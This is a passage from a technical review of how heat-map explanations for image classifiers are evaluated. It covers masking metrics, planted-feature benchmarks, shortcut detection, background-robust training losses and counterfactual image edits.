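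ROAD uses neighbouring pixels to fill in an isolated pixel with nearly its old value, so removing that pixel may appear to have no effect even if the network relied on it. ROAD fills a large hole with a smooth smudge, which hides the object but does not look like a photograph. Rong and colleagues report that some inconsistencies remain.

Picard and colleagues found this trade-off in every case they examined. The replacements that removed the most information also moved images furthest from ordinary ones, and none of the existing replacements they tried avoided both problems. The network often made a confident prediction even when the whole image consisted of the replacement. They propose generating a replacement image for each network that brings the activations in its second-to-last layer to zero, which improves the trade-off without eliminating it. Filling the removed region with generated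 content introduces a different bias, which comes from whatever the generator learned.

Hsieh and colleagues avoid removing pixels, so they don't need to choose a replacement value. They search for the smallest change, confined to the highlighted pixels, that makes the network switch to another class. If the highlighted pixels are important, this change should be smaller than the one needed in the remaining pixels. But changes designed to fool a network can work through patterns that never appear in photographs, so a region that is easy to attack may not be the one that produced the original answer.

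### SHAPE and the unreadable maps

*Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation Metrics Trustworthy?* (Chowdhury, Prabhushankar and colleagues, 2024) criticizes masking tests by presenting SHAPE, a method that gets excellent scores even though its maps are mostly scattered blotches that people cannot interpret. Prabhushankar and AlRegib, who both worked on that paper, had used masking tests in 2021 as evidence for CausalCAM.

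SHAPE uses random masks, as RISE does, but scores a pixel by the average loss of probability over the masks that *hide* it:

$$N(\lambda) = E\big[f(I) - f(I \odot M) \mid M(\lambda) = 0\big]$$

| Network and test | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | RISE | SHAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, insertion | 0.684 | 0.712 | 0.769 | **0.771** |
| ResNet50, deletion | 0.223 | 0.209 | **0.091** | 0.104 |
| ResNet101, insertion | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.788 | **0.844** |
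| ResNet101, deletion | 0.174 | 0.166 | 0.150 | **0.088** |
| VGG16, insertion | 0.614 | 0.642 | **0.755** | 0.731 |
| VGG16, deletion | 0.118 | 0.134 | **0.099** | 0.101 |

SHAPE scores better than Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ on every network. It scores better than RISE in three of six comparisons, and its lead is large only on ResNet101. Absolute scores mean little, since Grad-CAM's deletion score on ResNet50 is 0.223 here but was 0.123 in the RISE paper, which used a different sample of pictures.

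Chowdhury and colleagues describe RISE as measuring sufficiency and SHAPE as measuring necessity. The two rankings are in fact the same if both methods use the same masks. Let $p$ be the chance that a mask leaves a pixel visible, and $\bar f$ the average probability over all masks. Then $\bar f$ is $p$ times the average with the pixel visible plus $1-p$ times the average with it hidden, and substituting this into the formula for SHAPE gives

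$$N(\lambda) = \Big[f(I) - \frac{\bar f}{1-p}\Big] + \frac{p}{1-p}\,S(\lambda)$$

The bracket is the same for every pixel, so a higher RISE score always means a higher SHAPE score. Deletion and insertion use only the order of the pixels, so with enough masks the two methods would get identical results. (This assumes that the loss of probability keeps its sign when a mask happens to raise the probability.)

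SHAPE uses different settings from the original RISE. Its masks leave only a tenth of the picture visible, while RISE's leave half. SHAPE therefore measures what a region contributes when about 90% of the picture is already black. Necessity usually means the effect of removing a region from an otherwise complete picture, which SHAPE does not measure.

These settings could also explain some of the blotches. With so little visible, the network probably gives the masked pictures almost no probability, so every mask gets nearly the same weight. A pixel's score then depends heavily on how often the masks happened to hide it. Out of 6,000 masks, about 600 show any given pixel, with a typical chance variation of 23. Suppose the network gives the whole picture a probability of 1, and showing an important region raises the average probability of the masked pictures from 0.02 to 0.05. Over 600 masks,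 the gain adds up to 18, less than the chance variation. This affects RISE less, because it weights each mask by the small probability that remains.

But noise alone would not beat Grad-CAM on three networks, so the ranking must also reflect how the networks respond to masking. A network may depend on background texture or scattered details that mean nothing to a person, and a faithful map would then look like SHAPE's. So unreadable maps don't prove the tests wrong, though Chowdhury and colleagues argue that they do and that people should therefore take part in the evaluation.

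A third possibility, between a fooled test and a faithful map, is that SHAPE correctly finds the pixels that matter in mostly black pictures, and the deletion test rewards it for that because the test also blackens pixels. The map and the score may then both have little to do with how the network handles the original photograph. The high scores are weak evidence because SHAPE optimises nearly what the tests measure. The maps' appearance is also weak evidence, since it bears only on their plausibility.

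Two experiments would help to decide whether to trust the map. The first is to run SHAPE again with new random masks. Blotches that move are noise. If they stay in place, the second is to change only the highlighted background in an otherwise complete photograph, replacing it with something more natural than black. A change in the network's answer would support the map, and no change would support Chowdhury and colleagues' suspicion of the tests.

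### When the metric becomes the training goal

Other methods optimise the scores explicitly. In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) train a second network to produce heat maps. For ImageNet, they first made maps with 14 existing methods and kept only those that passed a cut-off on all ten of their faithfulness metrics, including deletion and insertion. The second network learned to imitate these maps, and then to make the total score of any set of patches match the drop in probability when those patches are removed. They evaluated this network with the same ten metrics.

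DeepFaith had the best average rank on all 12 tasks, which covered images, text and tables, but it was not the best on every metric. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, it had the highest insertion score but ranked sixth of 15 on deletion (0.106), behind methods including Integrated Gradients (0.078) and Grad-CAM (0.088).

The ten metrics are also less independent than they look. Region perturbation is the average drop in probability as the top patches are removed, and deletion is the average probability that remains, so the two must add up to roughly the network's average probability on the whole pictures. On ResNet50, the sum is between 0.741 and 0.744 for all 14 rival methods, but 0.783 for DeepFaith. On EfficientNet, it is 0.69 for the others and 0.765 for DeepFaith. DeepFaith's scores on these two tasks therefore seem to come from different pictures, which the networks classified with more confidence.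 That would help it on metrics that reward a large drop and hurt it on deletion, so the comparison is unreliable whether or not it favours DeepFaith. The appendix also prints the same table of results for two different tasks, one with eye scans and one with ImageNet.

Guo and colleagues prove that a map which predicts the effect of removing every set of patches better than any other map would be optimal on all ten metrics. The proof assumes that such a map exists, and for many pictures it doesn't. Suppose a picture has two beaks and a body. Masking one beak has no effect, masking the body has a small one, and masking both beaks has a large one. If masking a beak and the body has only the small effect of the body, no set of scores fits:

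- Masking the body matters more than masking the second beak, so the body needs the higher score.
- Masking both beaks matters more than masking the first beak and the body, so the second beak needs the higher score.

Any single map has to get one of these comparisons wrong, and training can only choose which.

Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, are more explicit about their assumptions. Their method, Ra-NEM, trains a network to rank pixels so that showing only the top $k$ preserves the original output, for randomly chosen $k$. This directly optimises the area under the insertion curve, which they justify on the condition that faithfulness in this sense is desirable. They also state that one ranking can be best for every $k$ only if the best set of $k$ pixels always lies inside the best set of $k+1$. This fails if one patch is the best single piece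 of evidence but the best pair consists of two other patches. The ranking then has to do worse at one size to do better at another, and maximising the area under the curve determines that trade-off.

Training an explanation method to optimise deletion and insertion scores would be justified if they measured faithfulness perfectly. But they also reward maps that exploit the network's reactions to black or blurred pixels, and training will raise the scores this way as readily as by making the maps more faithful. A high score on the training metric then shows only that the training worked. Testing whether the map is faithful requires an intervention not used in training, such as attention masking for a method trained on blurred images.

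## Experiments in which the feature the model uses is known

Deletion and insertion tests have no known correct answer to compare a heat map with, and their masks can distort the network's response. Researchers can avoid both problems by choosing a feature in advance, building the training data so that a network has to rely on it, and then checking whether the heat map highlights it.

When researchers plant the feature in the data, they know the right answer from the design and don't have to black out parts of an image to find it. However, the results may not carry over to ordinary networks. A planted feature is usually simple and confined to one place, while an ordinary network may combine many overlapping cues. A method that misses a planted watermark will probably miss subtler features too, but one that finds it may still fail on ordinary photographs.

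### Planting a feature

Even if every picture of one class has a watermark, a network can ignore it and classify the pictures by the objects in them. To prevent this, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, take photographs of two similar bird species, give each photograph one of two labels at random, and watermark every photograph with the first label. The birds no longer predict the labels, so a network can do better than chance only by using the watermark. On 200 test photographs, a network that ignored it would have less than a 1 in $10^{43}$ chance of reaching 95% accuracy.

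A network can also use the absence of a planted feature. Suppose one class has a watermark along the top edge and the other has one along the bottom. The network may choose the second class because the top edge is empty, and a heat map that highlights the empty edge is then correct. Zhou and colleagues therefore count highlighting as correct in any region that a planted change could affect.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-34 networks, each on images with one of five planted changes: a watermark, blur, noise, or a shift in brightness or hue. For the 70 networks that exceeded 95% accuracy, they measured the share of a heat map's total score that fell inside the region that could change. The share should be close to 100%, but none of the five methods tested, including Grad-CAM, came consistently near it. SHAP did best, with an average of 69%. The region covered 40% of the picture on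 average, so a random map would have scored 40%, and SHAP's average was only about halfway between that and a perfect score.

As training went on and accuracy rose, the networks must have relied more on the planted change. Only SHAP showed this clearly, and only for watermarks. SHAP was also better at detecting conspicuous watermarks than faint ones, although people need a heat map most for the faint ones.

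A standard of 100% is somewhat too strict, though. To tell whether someone has brightened a patch of sky, a network may have to compare it with the sky around it. The surrounding pixels carry no information about the label by themselves, but the network uses them, so a faithful map could give them part of the score. This objection is weaker for a watermark, which a network can recognise without looking at the rest of the picture.

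### Comparing two networks

Yang and Kim (2019) set a less demanding test in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*. They asked only whether a heat map shows that a feature matters more to one network than to another. Their dataset, BAM, contains 100,000 pictures, each with one of ten kinds of object, such as a dog or backpack, pasted into one of ten kinds of scene, such as a bedroom or bamboo forest. Each kind of object appears equally often in each kind of scene.

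Yang and Kim trained one ResNet-50 to name the object and another to name the scene. When they removed the objects, the object network's accuracy fell to 9.7%, no better than guessing, while the scene network's rose from 94.0% to 95.5%. Removing an object from a BAM picture restores the original photograph, so this check doesn't require filling the space with black or blurred pixels.

A heat map should give the pasted object a much higher score for the object network than for the scene network. Of the heat-map methods, Grad-CAM showed the largest difference. Only TCAV, which measures how strongly an output depends on a concept that the user defines with example pictures, did better. Guided backpropagation did badly because it traced the outline of a pasted dog even when the dog mattered little. To pass a second test, the scene network's map had to score a pasted object lower than the scenery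 it covered. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient passed most often.

A third test is less convincing. Yang and Kim adjusted the pixels of a pasted dog until the network's logits were almost the same with and without it, and expected the heat map to stay the same too. With most methods other than Grad-CAM and the plain gradient, the dog's region became much brighter in over 80% of pictures. But the logits can stay the same even if the network uses the dog, because one part of the dog may raise a logit by 5 while another lowers it by 5. Yang and Kim kept only positive scores, so an accurate map would then become brighter and fail the test.

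They also trained a finer series of networks on pictures in which dogs appeared throughout one scene class, two classes, and so on up to all ten. A dog is a good clue to the scene when only one class contains dogs, but becomes less useful as more classes do, and is useless when all ten do. Zhou and colleagues object that a network could still ignore the dog and use only the scenery, in which case a low score for the dog would be right.

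The removal check largely answers this objection for bamboo forests, the class that Yang and Kim tested. When dogs appeared in one to six classes, removing them cut accuracy on bamboo forests by 14 to 21 percentage points, so the network was using them. Yang and Kim expected this effect to weaken gradually as dogs appeared in more classes, but it fell abruptly at seven, and from there on removing the dogs cut accuracy by at most 2 points. Grad-CAM's scores followed these drops closely, which shows that it can distinguish a dog that matters to the network from one that doesn't. This match is weaker evidence that Grad-CAM can measure how much a dog matters, because the drops were all either large or close to zero.

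### Removing parts of a bird

Measuring how much each part of an object matters to a network requires removing parts without producing pictures unlike those it was trained on. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) does this with computer-drawn birds. Each bird has a beak, eyes, wings, feet and a tail, chosen from a small set of designs that allows 2,592 combinations, and fifty of these combinations serve as species. The 50,000 training pictures include birds with parts missing, so removing a part, such as the beak, does not produce an unfamiliar kind of picture. When a training bird lacks parts, every species that has all the remaining parts counts as correct.

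Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method. To test correctness, they removed one part at a time and recorded how far the logit of the right species fell. They then compared the ranking of parts by this drop with the total heat-map score on each part. Every method did poorly, tending to find the important areas but not their order of importance. Grad-CAM and RISE were also more likely to leave out parts that mattered, perhaps because their maps are coarse and the parts are small. The order of the methods changed from one network to another, so a method that works well on VGG16 may do worse on a ResNet-50.

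The low correctness scores may be partly due to the test. With 50 species drawn at random from 2,592 combinations, the four remaining parts still identify the species about 86% of the time when the tail is missing, and 96% of the time when the eyes are missing. A good network would give the same answer whichever part was missing, and the "true" ranking would depend on small differences in a logit. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the network handles each part separately, which real networks may not do.

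Using the logit also has a drawback. Grad-CAM's map in the spoonbill example would pass this test perfectly, even though it highlights the bird's body, which doesn't help to tell a spoonbill from a flamingo.

The birds are well suited to testing contrastive explanations because, if two species differ only in their beaks, the beak is the only correct answer to "Why P, rather than Q?" Hesse and colleagues used such pairs to test counterfactual visual explanations, a method that swaps cells between the activation maps of two pictures to change the network's answer. Even when both birds were seen from the same angle, an average of 1.65 swaps did not involve the same part in both pictures. Hesse and colleagues consider these swaps meaningless to people, but this is an objection about plausibility, since a swap that looks absurd to a person may still change the network's answer. They did not test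 the 2020 contrast map or CausalCAM, but the same pairs would show whether CausalCAM keeps the beak or subtracts it.

### Shortcuts that nobody has pointed out

In all these experiments, the researchers know which feature to look for, but a doctor or engineer who checks a network for shortcuts usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied this harder problem in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added one of three shortcuts to images from a single class: a hospital tag, a pair of stripes, or a blurred background.

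To check that a network had learned a shortcut, they took pictures that it did not assign to the chosen class, added the tag, and counted how many it now assigned to that class. A network counted as relying on the shortcut if more than 85% switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for each of the three shortcuts. This test is more reliable than assuming that a network uses whatever correlates with the label. Zhou and colleagues studied networks trained on an earlier dataset by members of the same group, in which the background perfectly predicted whether the label was dog or bird. They found that these networks could classify well from the animal alone or the background alone.

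The researchers could easily find the tag when they knew about it, but the heat maps also highlighted it in normal networks. The table gives the structural similarity between each method's map and an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A score of 1 means the two images are identical.

| Method | Hands: network uses the tag | Hands: normal network | Dogs: network uses the tag | Dogs: normal network |
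|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

For the dogs, the plain gradient resembled the ideal map more closely when the network did *not* use the tag. Someone who saw only that map could wrongly conclude that the network used the tag. Guided backpropagation had the highest scores both for networks that used the tag and for normal ones, which fits Yang and Kim's finding that it traces edges whatever the network does. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone who was looking for it.

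To imitate a user who doesn't know about the tag, Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of a shortcut network and a normal one on pictures without the tag. They conclude that the maps would not alert the user, but they overstate how well their figures support this. For three of the four methods, the similarity was between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak on their own scale, so the maps did differ. But the maps of two normal networks trained separately might differ just as much, and without that comparison it is unclear whether the difference would warn the user.

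Their experiment with people is more informative. They asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some participants knew that shortcuts were possible. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, the most influential training pictures, or only the classifier's predictions.

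Among participants who were not warned, the median rating with predictions alone was 4 for both the normal classifier and the one with a shortcut. With SmoothGrad maps, it was 4 for the normal classifier and 3 for the one with the shortcut. The maps made people less sure of the faulty classifier but did not lead them to reject it. The SmoothGrad medians were the same among participants who were warned. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the faulty classifier, with a median of 2. TCAV had an advantage because users have to name a concept, such as "tag", before they can get a score for it.

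Heat maps may also be less helpful than simpler aids. Adebayo and colleagues cite a large study by Nguyen and colleagues in which heat maps helped people no more than the most similar pictures from the training set did. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare how well different kinds of explanation detect unknown shortcuts, and its full title includes the more hopeful claim that some explanations may be effective. Adebayo and colleagues got bad results for other methods but left Grad-CAM out of their 2022 experiments, so neither their results nor BAM's good results for Grad-CAM settle how well people would do with it.

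### When the surroundings change

Another method is to keep the object and change everything around it, rather than plant a feature. Adhikari and Mopuri (2024) did this in *Lost in Context* with 3,602 pictures from ImageNet-9, a set of photographs in nine broad classes. An ordinary ResNet50 classified 95.9% of the original pictures correctly. Its accuracy fell to 89.6% with a background from another picture of the same class, 88.1% with a black background, and 83.8% with a background from a random class.

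Adhikari and Mopuri then divided each heat map's total score between the object and its surroundings. For pictures the network classified correctly, the surroundings' share hardly changed from one background to another. This is suspicious because a background from the wrong class is evidence against the right answer, so its share of a map for that answer should be lower than when the background fits. For pictures the network got wrong, the surroundings' share was about 20% higher, which is what a faithful map would show if the background had caused the mistake.

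The maps also gave more than 30% of their score to the surroundings when these were completely black. Adhikari and Mopuri found similar results with random noise or a uniform average colour, and they treat the whole amount as an error because such backgrounds contain no information. Some of it may not be an error, since a network that uses an object's outline has to use both sides of it. Stretching a coarse grid over the picture also spreads the score beyond the object's edge. But even if these effects explain all of the 30%, a similar share in an ordinary photograph doesn't prove that the network relies on context.

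Comparisons between networks are safer because this kind of spillover affects both. In Score-CAM maps, the surroundings received over 60% of the score for a ResNet50 trained only on ImageNet-9, and under 40% for one trained on the larger ImageNet. Consistent with the maps, changing the background lowered the first network's accuracy by an average of 14.9 percentage points and the second's by 10.0.

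### Training a network to ignore the background

Training can test whether a heat map correctly separates what the object contributes to an answer from what the background contributes. If the map is correct, training a network to shrink the contribution the map assigns to the background should make the network more robust when the background changes.

In 2026, Setpal and Liu ran experiments of this kind, starting with a version of Waterbirds in which every waterbird in the training set appears in front of water and every landbird in front of land. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 98.7% of test pictures correctly when the backgrounds followed this pattern, but only 41.7% when they were swapped, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. A network that used only the background would have got nearly all the swapped pictures wrong, so the birds still had some influence.

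To measure the background's influence on the map, they took the absolute scores of the merged ContrastiveCAM, which compares the correct class with the average of all the classes. With $C_{ij}$ for the score of a cell, and $H_{ij}$ equal to 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, the share is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{ij} |C_{ij}|\,(1-H_{ij})}{\sum_{ij} |C_{ij}|}$$

For the ordinary network on Waterbirds, the background had 46% of the score.

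Their remedy is a change to the loss. If $t$ is the correct class and $C_{(t,k)}$ is its ContrastiveCAM against class $k$, ordinary cross-entropy equals

$$\log \sum_k \exp\Big(-\sum_{ij} C_{(t,k)\,ij}\Big)$$

Any cell that favours the correct class makes this loss smaller, whether it lies on the bird or on the lake. Setpal and Liu's context-regularised cross-entropy keeps the formula for cells on the object but replaces $-C$ with $|C|$ for cells on the background:

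$$\log \sum_k \exp\Big(-\sum_{\text{object}} C_{(t,k)\,ij} + \sum_{\text{background}} |C_{(t,k)\,ij}|\Big)$$

For example, in a problem with two classes, the bird might contribute 2 and a single background cell 3, both in favour of the correct class. The ordinary loss is $\log(1+e^{-5})$, or 0.007. The new loss is $\log(1+e^{-2+3})$, or 1.31, and it would fall to 0.13 if the background contributed nothing. If the background cell counted 3 against the correct class, both losses would be 1.31. The new loss therefore differs only in that it penalises helpful backgrounds instead of rewarding them.

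The table shows how an ordinary ResNet-50 changed when Setpal and Liu trained it with the new loss, using maps of 7 × 7 cells. Spawrious consists of AI-generated pictures of four dog breeds in various places, and ImageNet-BG of ImageNet pictures with replaced backgrounds.

| Test | Background's share of the map | Accuracy, usual backgrounds | Accuracy, changed backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 46.1% → 12.9% | 98.7% → 94.4% | 41.7% → 73.3% |
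| Spawrious (hardest version) | 44.8% → 14.9% | not given | 81.5% → 87.5% |
| ImageNet and ImageNet-BG | 31.8% → 14.9% | 82.9% → 81.9% | 74.8% → 75.8% |

The networks became more robust on all three datasets, though the gain on ImageNet-BG was only one point. Their accuracy on the usual backgrounds fell slightly, as expected when those backgrounds are useful clues. Maps of 14 × 14 cells, which follow an object's outline more closely, raised accuracy on changed backgrounds to 79.1% for Waterbirds and 76.8% for ImageNet-BG. The loss also helped other convolutional networks, but less reliably for the small ResNet-18, whose average accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 38% to 54% with a standard deviation of 10 points over three runs.

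A fourth dataset, Hard-ImageNet, has 15 classes of objects that usually appear in surroundings that suggest the class, such as a baseball player on a field. The test covers the object with a grey box, so a good network should fail. The ordinary network still named the right class 79% of the time, and the retrained one 46%. This is a large improvement, but random guessing would be right about 7% of the time, so the retrained network still gets a good deal of information from the surroundings.

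The new loss requires a mask for every training picture to show which cells belong to the object, but the finished network needs no masks. Waterbirds and Hard-ImageNet come with masks, and Setpal and Liu used existing segmentation models to produce them for the other two datasets. Setpal and Liu describe their method as tolerant of bad masks, because accuracy fell only slightly when they shifted, rotated and resized the masks to overlap the originals by about half.

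This is true for Waterbirds, where accuracy on changed backgrounds fell from 73.3% to 72.6%. On the hardest version of Spawrious, bad masks lowered accuracy from 87.5% to 82.2%, compared with 81.5% for ordinary training. On ImageNet-BG, they lowered it from 75.8% to 74.9%, compared with 74.8% for ordinary training. Bad masks therefore removed almost all of the benefit on these two datasets.

### Do the gains depend on the map?

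The fall in the background's share of the map is weak evidence that the network ignores the background, because the loss penalises nearly the same quantity. A network could also lower that share while still using the background, because information about the lake can reach last-layer cells on the bird, where the loss does not penalise it.

The accuracy on changed backgrounds is better evidence, since the loss does not measure it. It shows that training reduced the network's reliance on the background. But the retrained network still lost 21 percentage points of accuracy when the Waterbirds backgrounds changed, while its map attributed only 13% of the score to the background. One possible explanation is that information from the lake reaches the bird's cells.

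Setpal and Liu's comparison with other methods also shows that accuracy and maps can move in opposite directions. Energy-based loss (EBL), an earlier method that penalises positive scores on the background, raised accuracy on the changed Waterbirds pictures from 41.7% to 51.3%. Meanwhile, the background's share of the map *rose* from 46% to 56%. Either the network became more robust while relying more on the background, which is hard to believe, or the share is a poor measure of that reliance. (Both EBL figures vary by about 5 points between runs, so the true changes may be smaller.)

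A network can also become more robust without a heat map. Causal Feature Alignment uses the same masks to alter pictures or internal features, and it reached 72.7% on the changed Waterbirds pictures, which is indistinguishable from 73.3% given the spread between runs. Pasting the training birds onto the opposite backgrounds and training with ordinary cross-entropy reached 90.6%. This works on Waterbirds because it recreates the test conditions, but it lowered accuracy from 81.5% to 43.0% on the hardest version of Spawrious and from 74.8% to 72.8% on ImageNet-BG.

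On Waterbirds, Setpal and Liu's loss reached 73.3%, while GALS, a rival that guides training with Grad-CAM, reached 54.5%. They suggest that rival methods fall short because the Grad-CAM or HiResCAM maps they use don't subtract the other classes. But Waterbirds has only two classes, and they note that in this case those maps coincide with ContrastiveCAM, so the difference must come from the rest of the training procedure. GALS and EBL add their penalty to the ordinary loss with an adjustable weight, which Setpal and Liu left at its default of 1, although they write that it needs careful tuning. Training two networks on ImageNet with the new loss, one using ContrastiveCAM and the other plain HiResCAM, would isolate the effect of subtraction.

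An older study makes a similar comparison without any object masks. In 2020, Singh, Mahajan and colleagues, in *Don’t Judge an Object by Its Context*, worked with photographs that can have several labels at once. In the COCO-Stuff dataset, skis appear with a person in 2,209 pictures and without one in only 29, so a network may learn to recognise skis by the skier. Singh and colleagues looked for the 20 pairs of this kind in which a network's confidence in one label depended most on the presence of the other, and tried two remedies:

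- The first penalises overlap between the heat maps for "skis" and "person". To stop the maps from drifting off the objects altogether, it also keeps them close to the maps of an ordinary network trained beforehand.
- The second uses no heat maps during training. It splits the features in the last layer into two halves. When skis appear without a person, the network may learn only through the first half, and the picture gets extra weight because such pictures are rare. For all other pictures it uses both halves.

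They measured average precision, which is 100% if a network ranks every picture that contains the object above every picture that does not.

| Training | Object without its usual companion | Object with its usual companion | Objects in odd settings (UnRel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.5% | 66.2% | 42.0% |
| Penalty on overlapping maps | 26.4% | 64.9% | 45.3% |
| Split features | 28.8% | 66.0% | 52.1% |

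The UnRel column covers only three kinds of object. The gap between the first two columns also exaggerates the networks' dependence on context, because average precision tends to be lower for rare objects, and skis without a skier are very rare. Comparisons within a column don't have this problem, and the method without heat maps did better in all of them.

The first remedy may be weak because it keeps the new map close to the ordinary network's map. If the ordinary network's map for "skis" already covers the skier, this preserves the mistake. Singh and colleagues give a different reason, that forcing the maps apart prevents the network from using helpful context even when it is present, but their results fit either explanation.

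Better accuracy therefore shows that a training method works, but not that the map it uses is faithful. A more direct check of Setpal and Liu's division into bird and background would be to take individual pictures, replace the lake behind the bird with a forest, and compute the map again. If the division is right, the scores on the bird should stay the same, because the bird has not changed.

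## Edited images as counterfactual tests

Changing a feature in an image tests an explanation by showing whether the network's answer changes as the explanation implies. Examples include giving a bird a different beak, adding grey hair to a portrait, and adding a lesion to a healthy scan. Replacing the lake behind a waterbird with a forest tests the lake's influence more cleanly than covering the lake with a black patch, because the edited picture could pass for a photograph and contains a specific alternative to the lake.

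### What a valid edit requires

Suppose a contrast map marks the beak as the reason why a network answers "spoonbill" rather than "flamingo". One can test the map in four steps:

1. Work out what the map implies. A flamingo's beak should lower the probability of "spoonbill", while a small change to the pink body should make little difference.
2. Make each of these edits in a separate copy of the picture.
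3. Run the same network on the copies and compare its outputs with the original output.
4. Make a control edit of the same size somewhere else in the picture.

The new beak has to look like a flamingo's, or the edit has not changed the intended feature. The rest of the picture has to stay the same, and the edited image has to resemble the images the network was trained on, because otherwise the network may react only to how strange the image is. DeGrave and colleagues met these conditions fairly well when they swapped the letters on chest X-rays and used random patches as a control, but few features are as easy to cut out as a letter.

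An unchanged answer is harder to interpret than a changed one because the explanation may be wrong, the edit may be too weak, or a second feature may support the same answer, as in the picture with two beaks. It therefore helps to record the change in probability as well as the predicted class.

### Borrowed patches and painted-in regions

The new feature can come from a second photograph. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) start with two photographs, one that a network classifies as a crested auklet and one that it classifies as a red-faced cormorant. They replace one cell of the auklet's activation maps with one cell of the cormorant's, choosing the swap that most raises the probability of "cormorant", and repeat this until the classification changes. The VGG-16 layer where they swap cells has a 7 × 7 grid, so the first step compares 49 × 49 = 2,401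 swaps. In this example, the best swap involved both birds' beaks.

The explanation depends on the contrast class, as it should. On a dataset of 200 bird species, changing the classifier's answer took an average of 7.4 swaps when the alternative was a random species and 5.3 when it was a similar one. The first swap replaced the same cell 78% of the time when only the second photograph changed, but 42% when the alternative species changed too.

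Goyal and colleagues call the method faithful by design because the explanation comes directly from the network. But the method swaps activations inside the network, so the network never classifies an edited photograph, and the composite pictures in the paper are only illustrations. A cell at the cormorant's beak also carries information from its surroundings, so the combined activations may not correspond to any possible picture. Only 20% of the swaps paired the same body part in both birds, and Hesse and colleagues later found mismatched swaps in FunnyBirds too.

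Later work kept using the borrowed photographs for practical reasons. *Making Heads or Tails* (2022) points out that they are easy to obtain and that realistic counterfactuals were still hard to generate.

Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, instead remove a region and let a generative model, a network trained to produce images, paint in something that fits the surroundings. If $x_r$ is the region and $x_{\setminus r}$ the rest of the picture, the probability of class $c$ without the region is an average over possible fillings:

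$$p(c \mid x_{\setminus r}) = E_{x_r \sim p(x_r \mid x_{\setminus r})}\big[p(c \mid x_{\setminus r}, x_r)\big]$$

Chang and colleagues searched both for the smallest region whose replacement lowers the class's score and for the smallest region that keeps the score high when everything else is replaced. The first search produced more artefacts. They suggest this is because there are very many ways to change a picture that favour one of the other 999 ImageNet classes. Adversarial examples, pictures with tiny changes that fool a network, also rely on this. Because of the artefacts, Chang and colleagues used the second search, so most of their maps show sufficient regions rather than necessary ones.

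A filling that matches its surroundings can also hide a shortcut. Suppose a network gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.98 for a gull in front of a lake and 0.20 for the same gull in front of land. If the generator learned from Waterbirds, it will paint water behind a gull about 95% of the time. The average probability after removing the lake and filling the gap is 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.94. The lake seems to matter little because the probability drops by only 0.04, although replacing the lake with land would lower it by 0.78.

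### The effect of a concept

A single edited picture does not show how much a feature matters to a network in general. Yash Goyal, the first author of the patch-swapping paper, took up this question with other researchers in the same year. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect of a concept $C$, such as "contains a car", as

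$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C, f) = E[f(I) \mid do(C=1)] - E[f(I) \mid do(C=0)]$$

where $f(I)$ is the network's output for image $I$. Without the $do$, which marks an intervention, the formula would compare photographs that happen to contain cars with photographs that don't, and these may differ in many other ways.

They measured the difference with pictures of a single bar. The network had to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, and the concept was the bar's colour, red or green. Because the pictures were drawn by a program, they could recolour each bar and compute the effect of colour exactly. They then estimated the same effect with a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it from the code. One version of this method generates new pairs of bars that differ only in colour, and the other recolours a given picture.

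| Red among horizontal / vertical bars | True effect of colour | Difference without intervening | Estimate from new pairs | Estimate from given pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 98% / 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.04 |

In the first row the network does not use colour, yet its output differs between red and green bars because more of the red bars are horizontal. The estimates from new pairs are close to the truth in every row. The estimates from given pictures are far too low whenever the network uses colour, and explaining an individual decision requires editing a given picture. The same gap appeared with photographs of bathrooms and showers into which the researchers had pasted an object. In the most biased dataset, the object's true effect was 0.69, and the estimates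 were 0.65 from new pairs and 0.35 from given pictures.

Goyal and colleagues suggest two checks for datasets where the true effect is unknown. Changing the label, such as turning a 3 into a 7, should have a large effect on the classifier's output, and changing a random tag should have almost none. Their generator passed both checks on images of coloured digits. But the second check is easy to pass because a random tag is unrelated to everything else in the image. A generator is more likely to fail when two concepts usually occur together and it changes both instead of only the intended one.

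### Grey hair and glasses

Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, ask how often changing a concept would be enough to change the answer. For a concept $z$ that is absent and a prediction $\hat y$ that is 0, the probability of sufficiency is

$$P\big(\hat y_{do(z=1)} = 1 \mid z = 0, \hat y = 0\big)$$

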